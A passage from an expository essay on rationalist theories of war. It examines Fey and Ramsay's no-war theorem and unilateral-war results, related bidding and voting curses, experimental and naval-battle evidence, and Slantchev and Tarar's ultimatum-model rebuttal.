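3. Only B and C can now be quiet. Type B has an even chance against both, so it holds back.

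The nine possible pairs, each with probability 1/9, turn out as follows.

| Country 1 | Country 2 | Who is optimistic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | both | war |
| A | B | both | war |
| B | A | both | war |
| B | B | both | peace |
| A | C | country 1 only | war |
| C | A | country 2 only | war |
| B | C | country 1 only | peace |
| C | B | country 2 only | peace |
| C | C | neither | peace |

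Two type B countries stay at peace though both are optimistic, and a type A country attacks a type C country that has no hope of gaining from war. Three of the four mutually optimistic pairs fight, compared with two of the four in which only one country is optimistic. A historian who studied many such crises would therefore find war more often where both sides were optimistic. But the pairs in the table fight exactly when at least one country is type A.

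Drawing the inference reduces the amount of war in this example. Naive countries would fight in eight of the nine pairs, all except C against C, while countries that condition on their choice mattering fight in five. In the dice game, the same reasoning raised the number of contests from 27 to 35. So when either side can start a war alone, drawing the inference does not always make countries fight more. The dice game has a single scale of strength, so players who stay out are easy targets for anyone just above them. In the example with gas and masks, the type that most wants to fight an aggressor has no advantage over anyone else.

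### Moving first, moving together and attacking regardless

Country 2 chooses after seeing country 1 hold back. If both chose at once, country 2 would make the same decision without this information. It would know that its choice mattered only if country 1 held back, so it would reason as if it had already seen country 1 do so. Country 1 can reason the same way even when it moves first, because its restraint matters only if country 2 will also hold back.

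Moving first does not let country 1 influence country 2 either. If country 1 attacks, the game ends, so country 2 acts only if country 1 has held back. There is only one way to hold back, so a country cannot use restraint to show that it is strong. Each country needs only one plan, specifying whether each of its types attacks or holds back, and a given pair of plans leads to the same result whichever country moves first.

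The order of moves does matter for one odd equilibrium. Suppose both countries choose at the same time and every type of each country attacks. If country 1 is certain to attack, country 2 cannot prevent war, so it loses nothing by attacking too. The same is true of country 1. As Fey and Ramsay note, "everyone attacks" is therefore an equilibrium of every such game, however terrible the war and however pessimistic both sides are.

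This equilibrium depends entirely on indifference. Type C never has better than even odds and war is costly, so it would do worse by attacking if there were even a slight chance that its opponent would hold back. If country 2 moves second and sees that country 1 has held back, then as type C it would keep the peace. "Everyone attacks" is therefore not a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in the three-type example. In the dice game, "everyone attacks" requires a player with a 1 to force a contest that she cannot win. Fear of surprise attack is a different and more serious cause of war, because a country that strikes first may improve its chances.

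### Bidders and voters

A familiar rule in the study of auctions is to consider only the cases in which one's choice affects the outcome. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the idea to three oil-company engineers who wrote in 1971 about bidding for drilling rights. Each company's experts estimate how much oil lies under a tract. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest estimate tends to win and so tends to pay too much. A careful bidder therefore asks what the tract would be worth if everyone else had bid less. Thaler reports 48 classroom auctions of jars each worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

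Another problem in Thaler's article resembles the unravelling of the dice game. A buyer makes an offer for a firm whose shares are equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to the present owners. Only the owners know this value, and they will accept any offer that covers it. The shares are worth 50 per cent more to the buyer. An offer of $60 loses money on average, even though the average share is worth $75 to the buyer. The owners accept $60 only when the shares are worth $60 or less to them, which is $30 on average, or $45 to the buyer. Every positive offer loses money on average for the same reason. More than 90 per cent of the people given the problem still made an offer.

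The buyer is in the same position as a player under mutual consent, because for both of them the other side's agreement is bad news. An auction winner also gets bad news, which is that rivals would not pay as much. In the unilateral dice game, the opponent's reluctance is good news for a player who is thinking of forcing a contest. All of them have to ask what must be true if their choice makes a difference. The answer makes the bidder more cautious, but it makes the player with a 3 more willing to force a contest.

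The rule can also lead someone to act against her own opinion. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) show this for elections in *The Swing Voter's Curse*. In their example, most voters think there is a 90 per cent chance that the status quo is better than the alternative, and at least one other voter knows the truth. Suppose all the uninformed voters support the status quo. One of their votes can then change the result only if informed voters support the alternative, which they do only when it is better. An uninformed voter should therefore switch to the alternative, although she thinks it is probably worse. This reasoning would fail if all of them switched, so they do best to abstain and leave the decision to the informed voters.

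Similarly, type B prefers war based on its own information but keeps the peace because of what must be true when its choice matters. But the voter wants the same result as the informed voters, so she can treat their choices as advice. A country cannot treat its opponent's restraint as advice, because what is good for one in war is bad for the other.

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) describes a similar problem among agents with shared interests. Several well-meaning agents can each take a step that would affect everyone. If each relies on its own judgement, they take the step too often, since one mistaken agent is enough. Here, too, an agent's choice matters only if all the others hold back. Because the others share its goals, their restraint is evidence that the step is unwise, so the agent should hesitate. An enemy's interests are opposed, so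 its restraint may instead be evidence that an attack would succeed.

### Whether people draw the inference

Carrillo and Palfrey tested their game on 56 Princeton students over 40 rounds, with opponents randomly reassigned each round. Each student received a strength between 0 and 100 and chose whether to fight or retreat. If either chose to fight, the stronger student received 1 and the weaker received nothing. If both retreated, each received a compromise payment of 0.50 in some sessions and 0.39 in others.

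In theory, the students should have fought at almost every strength, but they chose to fight only about 60 per cent of the time. Almost all of them fought above some level of strength and retreated below it. A strength of 50 beats half of all opponents, so a naive student would set this level at 50 when compromise paid 0.50 and at 39 when it paid 0.39. When both students chose at once, the median levels were 45.5 and 37.5, close to the naive levels. Given how the others played, the most profitable levels were 26 and 17. Many students could therefore have earned more by fighting more often, and they did not consistently improve with experience.

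The order of moves had a small effect, although in theory it should have had none. Students who had seen an opponent retreat fought at lower strengths than students who moved first, with median levels of 38 and 42 when compromise paid 0.50. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak, but it fits the idea that people interpret restraint more easily when they have seen it than when they must imagine it. The experiment is also an imperfect model of war, because fighting did not reduce the two students' total payment, and increased it when the compromise payment was lower.

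People do better in some related settings. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), experimental voters adjusted for the curse, though not completely. In *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory*, Ali, Mihm and colleagues (2021) compared games in which the better-informed player's choice was bad news for the other player with games in which it was good news. Subjects responded to both, but more strongly to bad news. If leaders are similar, they may learn to distrust an enemy who is eager to fight more readily than they learn to exploit one who is quiet. Failing to exploit a quiet enemy would prevent some wars in a contest like the dice game. But failing to see what an enemy's restraint implies would cause wars in the poison-gas example, because a type B country would attack opponents over whom it has no advantage.

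## Whether optimism on both sides still explains war

The no-war theorem rules out war in equilibrium when both sides must consent to it, but war does happen in equilibrium when either side can start one alone. Fey and Ramsay accepted this in 2007 but denied that it makes mutual optimism a valid explanation for war. If any single country can start a war, they wrote, "the presence or absence of mutual optimism is irrelevant". Their 2011 and 2019 drafts support this claim with two theorems.

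### One optimist is enough

The theorems use the framework of the no-war theorem, except that each side has an action that brings war whatever its opponent does. At least one pair of actions must also lead to a settlement. Both theorems concern pure strategies, in which each type chooses an action without randomising.

The first theorem is that war has positive probability in every pure-strategy equilibrium if and only if at least one type of one side is optimistic.

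For the "if" half, suppose that some type is optimistic but that there is an equilibrium with no war. Every type then receives the settlement. The optimistic type could guarantee war by attacking, and it values that war above the settlement, so it would attack, which is a contradiction. The naive estimate is the right one to use here because every type of the opponent holds back, so conditioning on the choice mattering excludes none of them.

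For the "only if" half, suppose that no type is optimistic, and that every type of each side plays its part of a pair of actions that leads to a settlement. A side that switches to another action either still gets a settlement or faces a war against all the opponent's types. Its naive estimate of that war is no better than the settlement, so it gains nothing by switching. The peaceful plan is therefore an equilibrium.

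Neither half of the proof compares one side's beliefs with the other's, so the theorem holds even if the two sides start from different priors. The proof does not use no-trade reasoning. If the only optimistic type has a one-in-a-million probability, the theorem guarantees some chance of war, but that chance may be tiny. An optimistic type also does not always fight, as the example of the type B country with gas masks showed.

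### Some wars lack a second optimist

The second theorem is that every pure-strategy equilibrium with war includes a state in which war happens and the two sides are not both optimistic. In Fey and Ramsay's terms, mutual optimism is never necessary for war.

Let g_i = p_i − c_i − r_i be side i's gain from war over the settlement in a given state. The chances of winning sum to 1 and so do the settlement shares, so g_1 + g_2 = −(c_1 + c_2), which is negative in every state.

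1. Suppose the theorem is false, so that in some equilibrium with war both sides are optimistic in every war state. Let W be the set of war states.
2. Take any of side 1's groups that contains a war state. Side 1 is optimistic there, so the average of g_1 over the whole group is positive.
3. The group may also contain peace states. If side 1 attacked, it would change the outcome only in those states. It chose not to attack, so the average of g_1 over them is zero or less.
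4. The average over the whole group is positive and the peace states don't raise it above zero, so the average of g_1 over the war states in the group must be positive.
5. Side 1's groups don't overlap, so combining them makes the average of g_1 over all of W positive. The same argument makes the average of g_2 over W positive.
6. The sum of the two averages is then positive. But g_1 + g_2 is negative in every state, which is a contradiction.

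Steps 5 and 6 repeat the addition at the end of the no-war proof, but here the proof assumes that both sides are optimistic and shows that this cannot be true in every war.

The restriction to pure strategies does not matter much. The first proof works unchanged if types randomise. The second works with the same steps if each state is weighted by the probability that war happens in it.

These exceptions can be fairly rare. Suppose that nine countries in ten are strong and one is weak, that strong countries always beat weak ones, and that equals have even chances. The settlement is an even split, and war costs each side 0.04. A strong country's naive chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, so it values war at 0.51 and is optimistic, while a weak country is not. In equilibrium, strong countries attack because only weak opponents hold back, and weak countries do not attack. Two strong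 countries meet 81 per cent of the time, and a strong and a weak one meet 18 per cent of the time, so about 82 per cent of wars are fought between two optimists.

The costs of war limit the share of wars that can involve mutual optimism. With an even split and a cost of c for each side, the two sides' gains from a war sum to −2c on average. Optimistic types gain on average from the wars they are in, so types that aren't optimistic must account for the whole shortfall. No single war can contribute more than 1/2 + c to it (c must be below 1/2, or nobody would be optimistic). At least a fraction 2c/(1/2 + c) of wars must therefore lack mutual optimism, which is about 15 per cent when c is 0.04. If c is small, the theorem is compatible with nearly every war having had an optimist on each side.

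### Leaders who ignore information

Fey and Ramsay extend the second theorem to imperfect reasoners whose information is nondeluded and nested, the same conditions as in their extension of the no-war theorem. The extension is false as stated, although they say the proof carries over almost unchanged. Three equally likely states, an even split and a cost of 0.05 for each side are enough for a counterexample.

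| State | Side 1's chance of winning | States side 1 thinks possible | States side 2 thinks possible | What both sides do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 1 and 2 | 1 | attack |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | hold back |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | hold back |

In state 1, both sides are optimistic: side 1 averages 0.35 and 0.85 to put its chance of winning at 0.6, while side 2 correctly puts its own at 0.65. Side 2 is right to attack. Side 1 reasons that its choice matters only in state 2, where it would probably win, so it attacks as well. In states 2 and 3, side 2 expects an even fight and holds back. Side 1 still thinks state 1 is possible, but side 2 would attack in that state anyway, so side 1 should consider only states 2 and 3 and hold back too. War therefore happens only in state 1, where both sides are optimistic.

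Side 1 never rules out the true state, and {1, 2} lies inside {1, 2, 3}, so its information meets both conditions. Its reasoning is still peculiar, because in state 1 it has ruled out state 3 but thinks it might be in state 2, where it would not have ruled out state 3. The proof in the drafts fails because it treats a side as having the same information in every state of a group.

One more condition excludes this case, namely that a leader would know at least as much as he knows now in any state he thinks possible. Fey and Ramsay list this condition among the requirements of rationality in 2007 but drop it when they define imperfect reasoners. With the condition restored, the theorem holds at least for games in which each side only chooses whether to attack. The overworked leader who draws no conclusion from silence meets the condition, so the extension still covers the kind of carelessness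 Fey and Ramsay had in mind.

### War without any optimist

The second theorem leaves open whether a war needs even one optimist. Fey and Ramsay's second example with three types shows that it does not. The example uses the same rules as the poison-gas example, but type C now has a weakness that either other type can exploit, and types A and B are equally strong.

| | Country 2 is A | Country 2 is B | Country 2 is C | Country 1's naive chance |
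|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Country 1 is B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Country 1 is C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

If war costs each country more than 0.05, even types A and B value war at less than 0.5, so no type of either country is optimistic. There is then an equilibrium in which nobody attacks, as the first theorem requires.

If the cost is between 0.05 and 0.15, there is also an equilibrium in which types A and B attack and type C doesn't. An opponent that doesn't attack is therefore type C. Type A or B has a 0.65 chance of beating it, and 0.65 − c is more than 0.5 for any cost below 0.15. A type C country would have only an even chance against such an opponent, so it doesn't attack either. Only a pair of type C countries avoids war, so war happens in eight of the nine pairs. In the poison-gas example, where two of the three types were optimistic,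 war happened in five.

In 2007 Fey and Ramsay announced a slightly stronger version of their second theorem, that there must be wars in which only one side is optimistic. But in their own example, eight pairs fight and none includes an optimist, which contradicts the stronger version.

Every type strictly prefers its own action in this equilibrium, whereas the equilibrium in which everyone attacks depends on indifference. It remains an equilibrium when country 2 moves second and sees that country 1 has held back.

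It is still an odd basis for an explanation of war, because every type of both countries would be better off in the peaceful equilibrium. With a cost of 0.1, types A and B can expect 0.45 from the warlike equilibrium and type C about 0.33, compared with 0.5 each under peace. Types A and B attack only because they expect the other side's types A and B to attack. That expectation has to be strong. At a cost of 0.1, attacking a quiet type A or B loses 0.1 on average, while attacking a quiet type C gains 0.05. Attacking therefore pays only if types A and B on the other side attack more than three times in four. (At exactly three in four they are indifferent, which gives the equilibrium in mixed strategies that Fey and Ramsay mention in a footnote.)

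The example shows that war can occur without optimism, but optimism still makes a difference. Without it, two governments that could talk beforehand would both have good reason to settle on the peaceful equilibrium, whatever their types. If some type is optimistic, they can't do this, because the first theorem shows that no equilibrium is entirely peaceful.

### Telling one side the truth

In the introductions to both drafts, Fey and Ramsay also state a result about one-sided information. In any state where both sides are optimistic, including one where they keep the peace, giving one side full information leaves only the other optimistic, and war must follow. They give no separate proof, but the result follows in a few steps when each side simply chooses whether to attack.

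1. The two sides' true gains from war sum to less than zero, so at least one of the two optimists would actually lose by fighting. Call it side 1. Let side 1 learn the true state, whatever it is, and let side 2 know that side 1 is informed. In the state in question, side 1 is no longer optimistic.
2. Suppose that side 2 holds back there. In every state that side 2 thinks possible, side 1 then attacks if it would gain by war and holds back if it would lose.
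3. Wherever side 1 gains by war, side 2 loses. Side 2's choice matters only if side 1 holds back, so when it conditions on that, it leaves out only states in which war would be bad for it.
4. Side 2 was already optimistic, and leaving out its worst states can only raise its estimate. It therefore attacks, which contradicts the supposition in step 2.

In the poison-gas example, two type B countries stay at peace even though both are optimistic, but they fight if country 1 always knows country 2's type. A type A country 1 then no longer attacks when it sees that country 2 has gas masks, because it would win only 30 per cent of the time. An opponent that does not attack a type B country 2 could therefore be any of the three types, including type A, which country 2 is likely to beat. Country 2's chance of winning against such an opponent rises from 0.5 to 17/30, so it attacks. It does so even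 when country 1 is type B and correctly expects an even fight, which leads to a war that neither country would have started before. Across the nine pairs, the number that fight rises from five to seven.

Fey and Ramsay take this as a sign that war is associated with one optimistic side rather than two. The result shows that correcting one side's optimism may not prevent war when the other side can attack alone. It is a less clean test of what causes war, because two things change at once. Country 1 loses its optimism in some states of the world, and country 2 draws a different inference from country 1's restraint. In the poison-gas example, the second change causes the war.

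### From "not necessary" to "not a cause"

In their 2011 draft, Fey and Ramsay argue from these results that mutual optimism doesn't cause war at all, and they call the two "just coincidental". They give the example of offices that are each shared by two graduate students, either of whom can turn on the light. The light is on in offices where only one student is present as well as in those where both are, so the right explanation for the light is that at least one student was in, not that both were. Since their second theorem guarantees wars without a second optimist, they argue that optimism on both sides is likewise the wrong explanation for war.

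The analogy is persuasive on one point, that finding optimism on both sides of a war does not show that the war required both. In the example where nine in ten countries are strong, both sides are optimistic in 82 per cent of wars. But when two strong countries fight, either would have attacked even if the other had not. Making one of them weak would have removed its optimism without preventing the war.

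But the 2011 draft also says that mutual optimism would be a useful theory of war if it were necessary or sufficient for war. Many causes are neither necessary nor sufficient for their effects. Smoking causes lung cancer, although many smokers never get the disease and some people who never smoked do. Mutual optimism could likewise make a difference in some wars, in combination with other conditions, even if other wars happen without it.

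In particular crises, optimism on one side is also neither sufficient nor necessary for war. In the poison-gas example, an optimistic type B and a pessimistic type C stay at peace, and in the second example eight pairs fight although nobody is optimistic. Fey and Ramsay still call unilateral optimism "a more important marker for war". Their first theorem supports that description, but it is about whether an optimistic type could exist, not about who is optimistic in a given crisis.

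The analogy also leaves out the inferences that Fey and Ramsay's models are designed to study. A student who turns on the light to read learns nothing from what her office mate would have done, whereas Alice and Bob each draw inferences from what the other would do. If Alice alone could force a contest in the dice game, she would do so on a 4, 5 or 6, which gives 18 contests in 36 rolls. When both can, there are 35, including the eight in which neither player is optimistic. Those eight happen because each player knows that the other would have forced a contest on a high roll. Optimism on both sides therefore contributes to them, but only through the high rolls that the players might have had.

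Real leaders may be in the same position. Even when neither government is confident, one can attack a neighbour that has not attacked, reasoning that a confident neighbour would already have done so. Someone who looked only at the two governments' actual estimates would conclude that optimism played no part in the attack.

The 2019 draft claims less than the 2011 one and no longer describes mutual optimism as an invalid explanation for war. Instead, Fey and Ramsay describe "a limited logical link" between leaders' beliefs and war, and say that war's association with mutual optimism "may be just coincidental" in some cases. They even allow that optimism on both sides might be one of several ingredients that lead to war. Their proofs support only this more cautious version.

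Whether the defender's optimism made a difference in a particular war depends on what the defender would have done without it. In these models, the state of the world fixes the settlement, so a pessimistic defender cannot offer the attacker more to avoid war. Once the attacker has decided to fight, the defender's optimism therefore has no effect. In a real crisis, a pessimistic government might make concessions, in which case its optimism would matter a great deal.

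Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, points out that when Russia ordered general mobilisation in July 1914, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. Debs acknowledges that this is a puzzle for a rationalist account of war. If one side can start a war alone, there is also the question of whether French optimism mattered, because Germany could attack whatever France thought. French optimism helps to explain the war only if a more pessimistic France would have restrained Russia or offered Germany a concession.

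### Secret allies and sailing ships

Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub's 2016 article "Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict", one of two empirical studies on the question, examines secret alliances. A secret alliance is a good example of private information about who would win, because it makes a state stronger than its opponent realises. According to *Causes of War*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the article, bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities exceed what its opponent expects. Bas and Schub conclude that mutual optimism is a plausible and significant trigger of conflict.

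A link between secret alliances and conflict would support the view that private information about strength leads to war, but it would not show that optimism has to be mutual. A secret ally raises the naive estimate of the state that has it. The opponent's estimate doesn't change, because it doesn't know about the ally, and it may or may not have been optimistic already. If the state with the ally can start a war unilaterally, the first theorem already predicts some risk of war from that state's optimism. Separating the two explanations would require comparing crises in which both sides had hidden strengths with crises in which only one did, and recording which side attacked.

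The political scientist David Lindsey came closer to the distinction between mutual consent and unilateral war by studying naval battles. The study is a chapter of his dissertation, *Essays on Information and Conflict* (2016), whose committee Slantchev chaired, and he later published it as an article. In the age of sail, an admiral could often avoid a battle by sailing away. Lindsey calls a battle mutual if either side could have escaped this way, so that fighting required both admirals' consent. He calls it unilateral if only one side could have escaped, since that side's admiral could force the other to fight.

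Lindsey predicts that strength visible to both admirals will forecast the winner better in unilateral battles than in mutual ones. If one squadron is plainly weaker and can leave, it will stay only if its admiral knows something that makes up for the disadvantage. The mutual battles that take place should therefore be close contests, whatever the visible balance of strength. A trapped squadron has to fight even when it is outmatched, so visible strength should predict the outcome of unilateral battles. Lindsey tested this on all squadron-level British naval battles from 1650 to 1833. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019), visible strength was substantially less predictive in mutual battles.

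This is good evidence that the rule for starting a fight affects which fights take place, and that admirals acted on private information. It doesn't distinguish mutual from one-sided optimism, because Lindsey sorted battles by who could leave rather than by what each admiral expected. The pattern would also appear if both admirals had drawn every inference they should have from the other's willingness to stay.

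The mutual battles also pose a problem for the no-war theorem because they happened even though either side could prevent them. Admirals most likely fought because sailing away could mean abandoning a convoy or a port to the enemy, and they would have to answer for it at home. The British executed Admiral John Byng in 1757 for failing to do his utmost against the French off Minorca. The no-war theorem allows for fighting by mutual consent when the penalties for backing down outweigh the expected losses from battle, and an admiral who remembered Byng might well have thought that they did.

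## Slantchev and Tarar's reply that peace must be acceptable to both sides

Slantchev and Tarar agree with Fey and Ramsay that mutual optimism is not the cause of a war if one side expects a great deal from fighting and the other cannot make concessions.

Slantchev and Tarar argue in their published reply that war in the usual models of crisis bargaining takes two decisions, since one side has to make a low offer and the other has to refuse it. They argue that peace should also take two decisions, and that the no-war theorem holds only because Fey and Ramsay allow one side to impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. Their argument differs from the simple rejoinder that an attacker needs nobody's consent.

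### A low offer and a refusal

Slantchev and Tarar's main example is the ultimatum model. D and S dispute a good of size 1, and D currently holds a small share, say 0.1. A strong D would win a war with probability 0.75 and a weak D with probability 0.25. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so war is worth 0.65 to a strong D and 0.15 to a weak one. Both types therefore prefer war to the status quo. D knows its own type, but S knows only that D is strong with probability q. S makes one offer, and D either accepts it or goes to war.

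A strong D accepts any share of at least 0.65, and a weak D accepts any share of at least 0.15. S therefore needs to consider only two offers, 0.65 and 0.15. An offer above 0.65 would concede more than necessary, an offer between the two would be accepted only by a weak D, who would also accept 0.15, and an offer below 0.15 would make war certain.

| S offers D | If D is weak | If D is strong | S's average result |
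|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | D accepts, S keeps 0.35 | D accepts, S keeps 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.15 | D accepts, S keeps 0.85 | war, worth 0.15 to S | 0.85 − 0.7q |

The low offer is better for S when 0.85 − 0.7q is more than 0.35, which means that q is less than 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. In general, if p_h and p_w are the strong and weak types' chances of victory, the threshold is

k = (p_h − p_w) / (p_h − p_w + c_D + c_S).

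This choice is the risk-return trade-off. Compared with the generous offer, the low offer gains S 0.5 if D is weak and loses S 0.2 if D is strong. The loss is the combined cost of war, because S could have kept the peace by offering a strong D exactly what war was worth to D. Since the possible gain is larger than the loss, S makes the low offer even at q = 0.7, accepting a 70 per cent chance of war. If war cost each side only 0.01, S would make the low offer at any q below 0.96.

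Slantchev and Tarar call D optimistic when it is strong, and S optimistic when q is no higher than k. Under this definition, which Fey and Ramsay reject, war happens if and only if both sides are optimistic.

| | D pessimistic (weak) | D optimistic (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| S pessimistic (q above 0.71) | peace: S offers 0.65 | peace: S offers 0.65 |
| S optimistic (q at or below 0.71) | peace: S offers 0.15 and D accepts | war: S offers 0.15 and D refuses |

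S avoids the mistake that naive players make in the dice game. It knows before making the low offer that only a strong D will refuse, so S will have only a one in four chance of winning any war that follows. The 0.15 in the first table already accounts for this.

Backing down has a different effect here than in the dice game. In the dice game, Alice can ignore the rolls on which Bob would decline. If S raises its offer to 0.65, it avoids a war with a strong D but gives a weak D 0.5 more than necessary, so S has to consider the cases in which there would have been peace anyway. The no-war proof can leave those cases out because its terms of peace don't depend on who backs down.

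### Two ways to keep the peace, at a price

Slantchev and Tarar reply that each side can guarantee peace, even though D's refusal starts the war. D can accept whatever S offers, and S can offer slightly more than 0.65. They concede that S's guarantee is weaker than the one in the no-war theorem, because a D that refused every offer would still fight, but no rational D would do that. War therefore happens only if S chooses not to make the safe offer and D chooses to reject the low one.

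In their 2007 article, Fey and Ramsay treat the risk-return trade-off as a different explanation of war from mutual optimism, which they take to mean that both sides believe, when war begins, that fighting will serve them better than settling. In the ultimatum model, S chooses between a larger offer that is sure to be accepted and a smaller one that might be rejected, and war follows if it is rejected. They add that the model gives S all the bargaining power and commits it to its first offer, and they doubt that either assumption is realistic. On bargaining power, they cite work by Bahar Leventoğlu and Tarar himself.

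Slantchev and Tarar reply that mutual optimism only describes what two sides believe, and that explaining war also requires showing how those beliefs lead to fighting. One way is the risk-return trade-off. Another is costly signalling, in which a side that thinks its opponent is overconfident takes a dangerous step to show its own strength. A third is that an optimistic state may build too small an army to deter a strong opponent. In their view, Fey and Ramsay removed all such mechanisms from the model and then found, unsurprisingly, that optimism had no effect. They say the cited work shows that other equilibria become possible when bargaining power is shared, and that some of these don't involve the trade-off. The trade-off is therefore not inevitable, but it may still be reasonable.

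This disagreement is partly about labels, but Blainey's account and the ultimatum model also differ in what the opponents are hopeful about. Blainey's leaders each expected to do well by fighting. In the ultimatum model, only D expects to gain from the war that takes place, while S hopes that D will give in. Russia was in much the same position as S in 1904, when it did not expect Japan to attack. The ultimatum model explains how that kind of confidence can lead rational opponents to war, but not how both could go to war expecting to gain from it.

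### Peace on terms that one side finds worse than war

Slantchev and Tarar's objection to the no-war theorem itself rests on an example with no private information. Each side has an even chance of winning, and war costs each side 1/4, so each values war at 1/4. The settlement gives S 4/5 and D 1/5. As the theorem requires, either side can bring about this settlement by negotiating.

| | D stands firm | D negotiates |
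|---|---|---|
| S stands firm | war: S gets 1/4, D gets 1/4 | S gets 4/5, D gets 1/5 |
| S negotiates | S gets 4/5, D gets 1/5 | S gets 4/5, D gets 1/5 |

D would rather fight, because 1/4 is more than 1/5. But if D stands firm, S negotiates, since 4/5 is much better than war for S, and D gets 1/5. If S stood firm, D would too and there would be a war, so S negotiates in every pure-strategy equilibrium. The theorem's prediction of peace is correct here, but the peace does not depend on what either side knows. D gets less than it would from war because it has no way to start one.

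In the ultimatum model, S would have to offer D at least 1/4 to avoid war, so it would offer exactly 1/4 and keep 3/4. War would not happen in this model either, but here it would be avoided because both sides found the terms acceptable.

Fey and Ramsay's dice game has the same feature. Once both players have drawn all the inferences, Bob declines no matter what he has rolled, so Alice learns nothing about his die from his refusal. If she holds a 6, a contest would be worth 5/6 − c to her, so she would like to play, but she can't because Bob will not agree. This is not odd in a wager, but it would be very odd if Alice were a strong state with a grievance and Bob were a neighbour she could invade.

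Slantchev and Tarar (2010) argue in *Online Appendix for “Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War”* that if any state could impose peace by declining to fight, the United States could have won the later phase of the Iraq war by declining to fight the insurgents, and Saddam Hussein could have kept power by not resisting the invasion. They conclude that any sensible model of a crisis should treat peace as a mutual act, which neither side can impose on terms that the other finds worse than war. They say war is mutual too, but only in the limited sense that a country under attack could always surrender and usually considers surrender worse than fighting.

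Fey and Ramsay defend the assumption by saying they meant it as a test, not as a realistic model. With fixed terms, they could not have limited the test to settlements that each side, given its own information, prefers to war. Neither side would then ever be optimistic, so there would be nothing to test.

Peace in Fey and Ramsay's later models of unilateral war meets Slantchev and Tarar's requirement that it be acceptable to both sides. For example, two type B countries with gas masks keep the peace because each prefers the settlement to war against an opponent that holds back. These models still differ from the ultimatum model in that neither country can improve its offer.

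### The hot line

Suppose S has made the low offer and D has refused it, so S now knows that D is strong. Fighting is worth 0.15 to S, but if S could make another offer, it would give D 0.65 and keep 0.35. Fey and Ramsay therefore hold that the war is not due to mutual optimism, because S no longer wants to fight and the rules of the game prevent it from making a new offer. They argue that if two countries have a "hot line" and both know that war is coming, at least one will want to call with a proposal that the other will accept.

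The hot line is an informal version of the no-war theorem's public-event assumption that both sides know war is coming while they can still settle. In the ultimatum model, S lacks this knowledge because it must make its offer before hearing D's answer.

Slantchev and Tarar first reply that S can remain optimistic after one refusal. Suppose D can be weak, moderately strong or very strong, and would win a war with probability 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 respectively. War costs each side 0.1, as before. Let the moderate type have probability 1/3, as in their example, and the very strong type 0.3, which leaves about 0.37 for the weak type.

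| S offers D | Types that accept | S's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | all three | 0.35 |
| 0.40 | weak and moderate | 0.465 |
| 0.15 | weak only | 0.49 |

S offers 0.15. If D refuses, S can rule out the weak type, and the probability that D is very strong rises from 0.30 to about 0.47. If S could then make one more take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would offer 0.40 rather than the 0.65 that guarantees peace, for an average payoff of about 0.39. A very strong D would refuse again and fight.

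This meets the objection only in part. After the first refusal, war is worth about 0.28 to S, less than the 0.35 it would keep by making the safe offer. So S still wants to avoid war, though it would try a smaller offer first. S would prefer war to the safe offer at this point only if it had initially given the very strong type a probability below about 8 per cent, and even then a second offer of 0.40 would be better than war. Slantchev and Tarar acknowledge that enough refusals would convince S, but reply that Fey and Ramsay still need to explain how S's optimism falls, which is the question a theory of crisis bargaining should answer.

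They then build a model with a permanent hot line. In each period S makes an offer. If D refuses, S can either let the refusal stand, which means war, or keep talking. If S keeps talking, the status quo remains in place and S makes another offer in the next period. S prefers the status quo to war and D does not.

1. S can always keep talking. It then receives its status quo share for ever, which is better for it than war, so it never lets a refusal stand.
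2. D therefore has no threat to make, and S has no reason to offer it more than it already holds.
3. D will not accept less than it already holds, so the division never changes.

If D holds 0.1, it will keep 0.1 forever, even if it is strong and could expect 0.65 from war. The appendix gives two equilibria of this kind. In one, S offers D its existing share and D accepts at once. In the other, S always offers less, D always refuses and the talks never end. Slantchev and Tarar write that "peace can be had for free", a result they call silly and intend as a criticism of the hot line. Fey and Ramsay expected that a side facing war would call with a better offer, but S does not have to offer anything if it can prevent war just by calling.

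Their point about being locked in also applies to the no-war theorem. The ultimatum model commits S to a war even if it would now make concessions to avoid one, while Fey and Ramsay's 2007 model keeps D at peace even if it would rather fight. Slantchev and Tarar think the first restriction is more realistic, because a dissatisfied state will eventually tire of fruitless talks and attack. S can also learn from D's answer because a final refusal is dangerous. With a permanent hot line, D could refuse without risk, and S would learn nothing from the refusal.

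However, their model gives S more than a telephone. It gives S a veto over war, since D cannot attack until S lets the refusal stand. A fairer test would let S call again but leave D free to attack once it had heard the last offer. Suppose, in the two-type model, that S can make a second and final offer after a refusal, that delay costs nothing and that q is below 0.71. War then still happens some of the time in every equilibrium:

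1. If war never happened, a strong D would have to receive at least 0.65 on average, because it could fight for that much.
2. A weak D could get the same terms by behaving as a strong one does, so S would keep no more than 0.35.
3. S can do better than this. It can offer nothing the first time, which both types will refuse, and then offer 0.15. That puts it back in the original ultimatum model, where the low offer averages more than 0.35.

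The same argument holds for any fixed number of calls. Another chance to talk does not help S identify a strong D, because a weak D would also refuse if it expected refusal to bring a better offer. This result supports Slantchev and Tarar's main point better than the permanent hot line does. Private information can lead to war even when S may change its offer, provided there is a last offer and D can fight after it.

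### Removing the assumptions one at a time

In the abstract of *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) accept that the no-war theorem is mathematically correct but say that it depends on two implausible assumptions. One is unilateral peace, meaning that either side can secure the settlement on its own. The other is that the sides' behaviour in the crisis does not affect the terms. If either assumption is dropped, they write, war happens in equilibrium when there is enough optimism.

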